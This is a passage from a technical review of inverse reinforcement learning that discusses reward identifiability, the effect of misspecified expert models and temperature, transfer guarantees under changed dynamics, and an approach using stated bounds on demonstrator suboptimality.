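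The same consideration explains an apparent conflict about transfer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the dynamics, two rewards that explain the same expert can be at distance 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee that a reward learned from one expert works in sufficiently similar environments, but they require the rewards to be bounded. In the machine example, a change of δ in the probability of wear leaves a term of 0.9δ[f(worn) − f(good)], which is small for small δ only if f is bounded.

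Skalse and Abate's longer paper also shows that a wrong temperature is the only mistake in the entropy-regularised model that is certain to preserve the ranking of all policies. This standard is strict, because a single reversed pair of policies violates it. Results that measure lost return instead allow for more error in the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and also Villin and colleagues, find that their transfer guarantees still hold if the experts are not quite optimal, with an extra error that depends on how far the experts fall short by their own standards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong model of the expert could cause large errors in the reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

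*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes the reward determined by the policy, the dynamics and the normalisation from the reward the expert actually pursues, which may differ. Even if the expert does not follow the model, the first reward is still unique, and the error bounds apply to it. This justifies using the estimate to summarise behaviour, for example to reproduce the expert's choices under the same conditions, but not reading 1.65 as what a worn machine earns for an owner who looks one period ahead.

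Learning the model of the expert from the same data is not a general solution. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring the simplest joint explanation always admits degenerate answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not use the softmax model. For each demonstrator, the analyst states an upper bound on how far the behaviour falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds. The bounds have to come from outside the log because this shortfall depends on the unknown reward.
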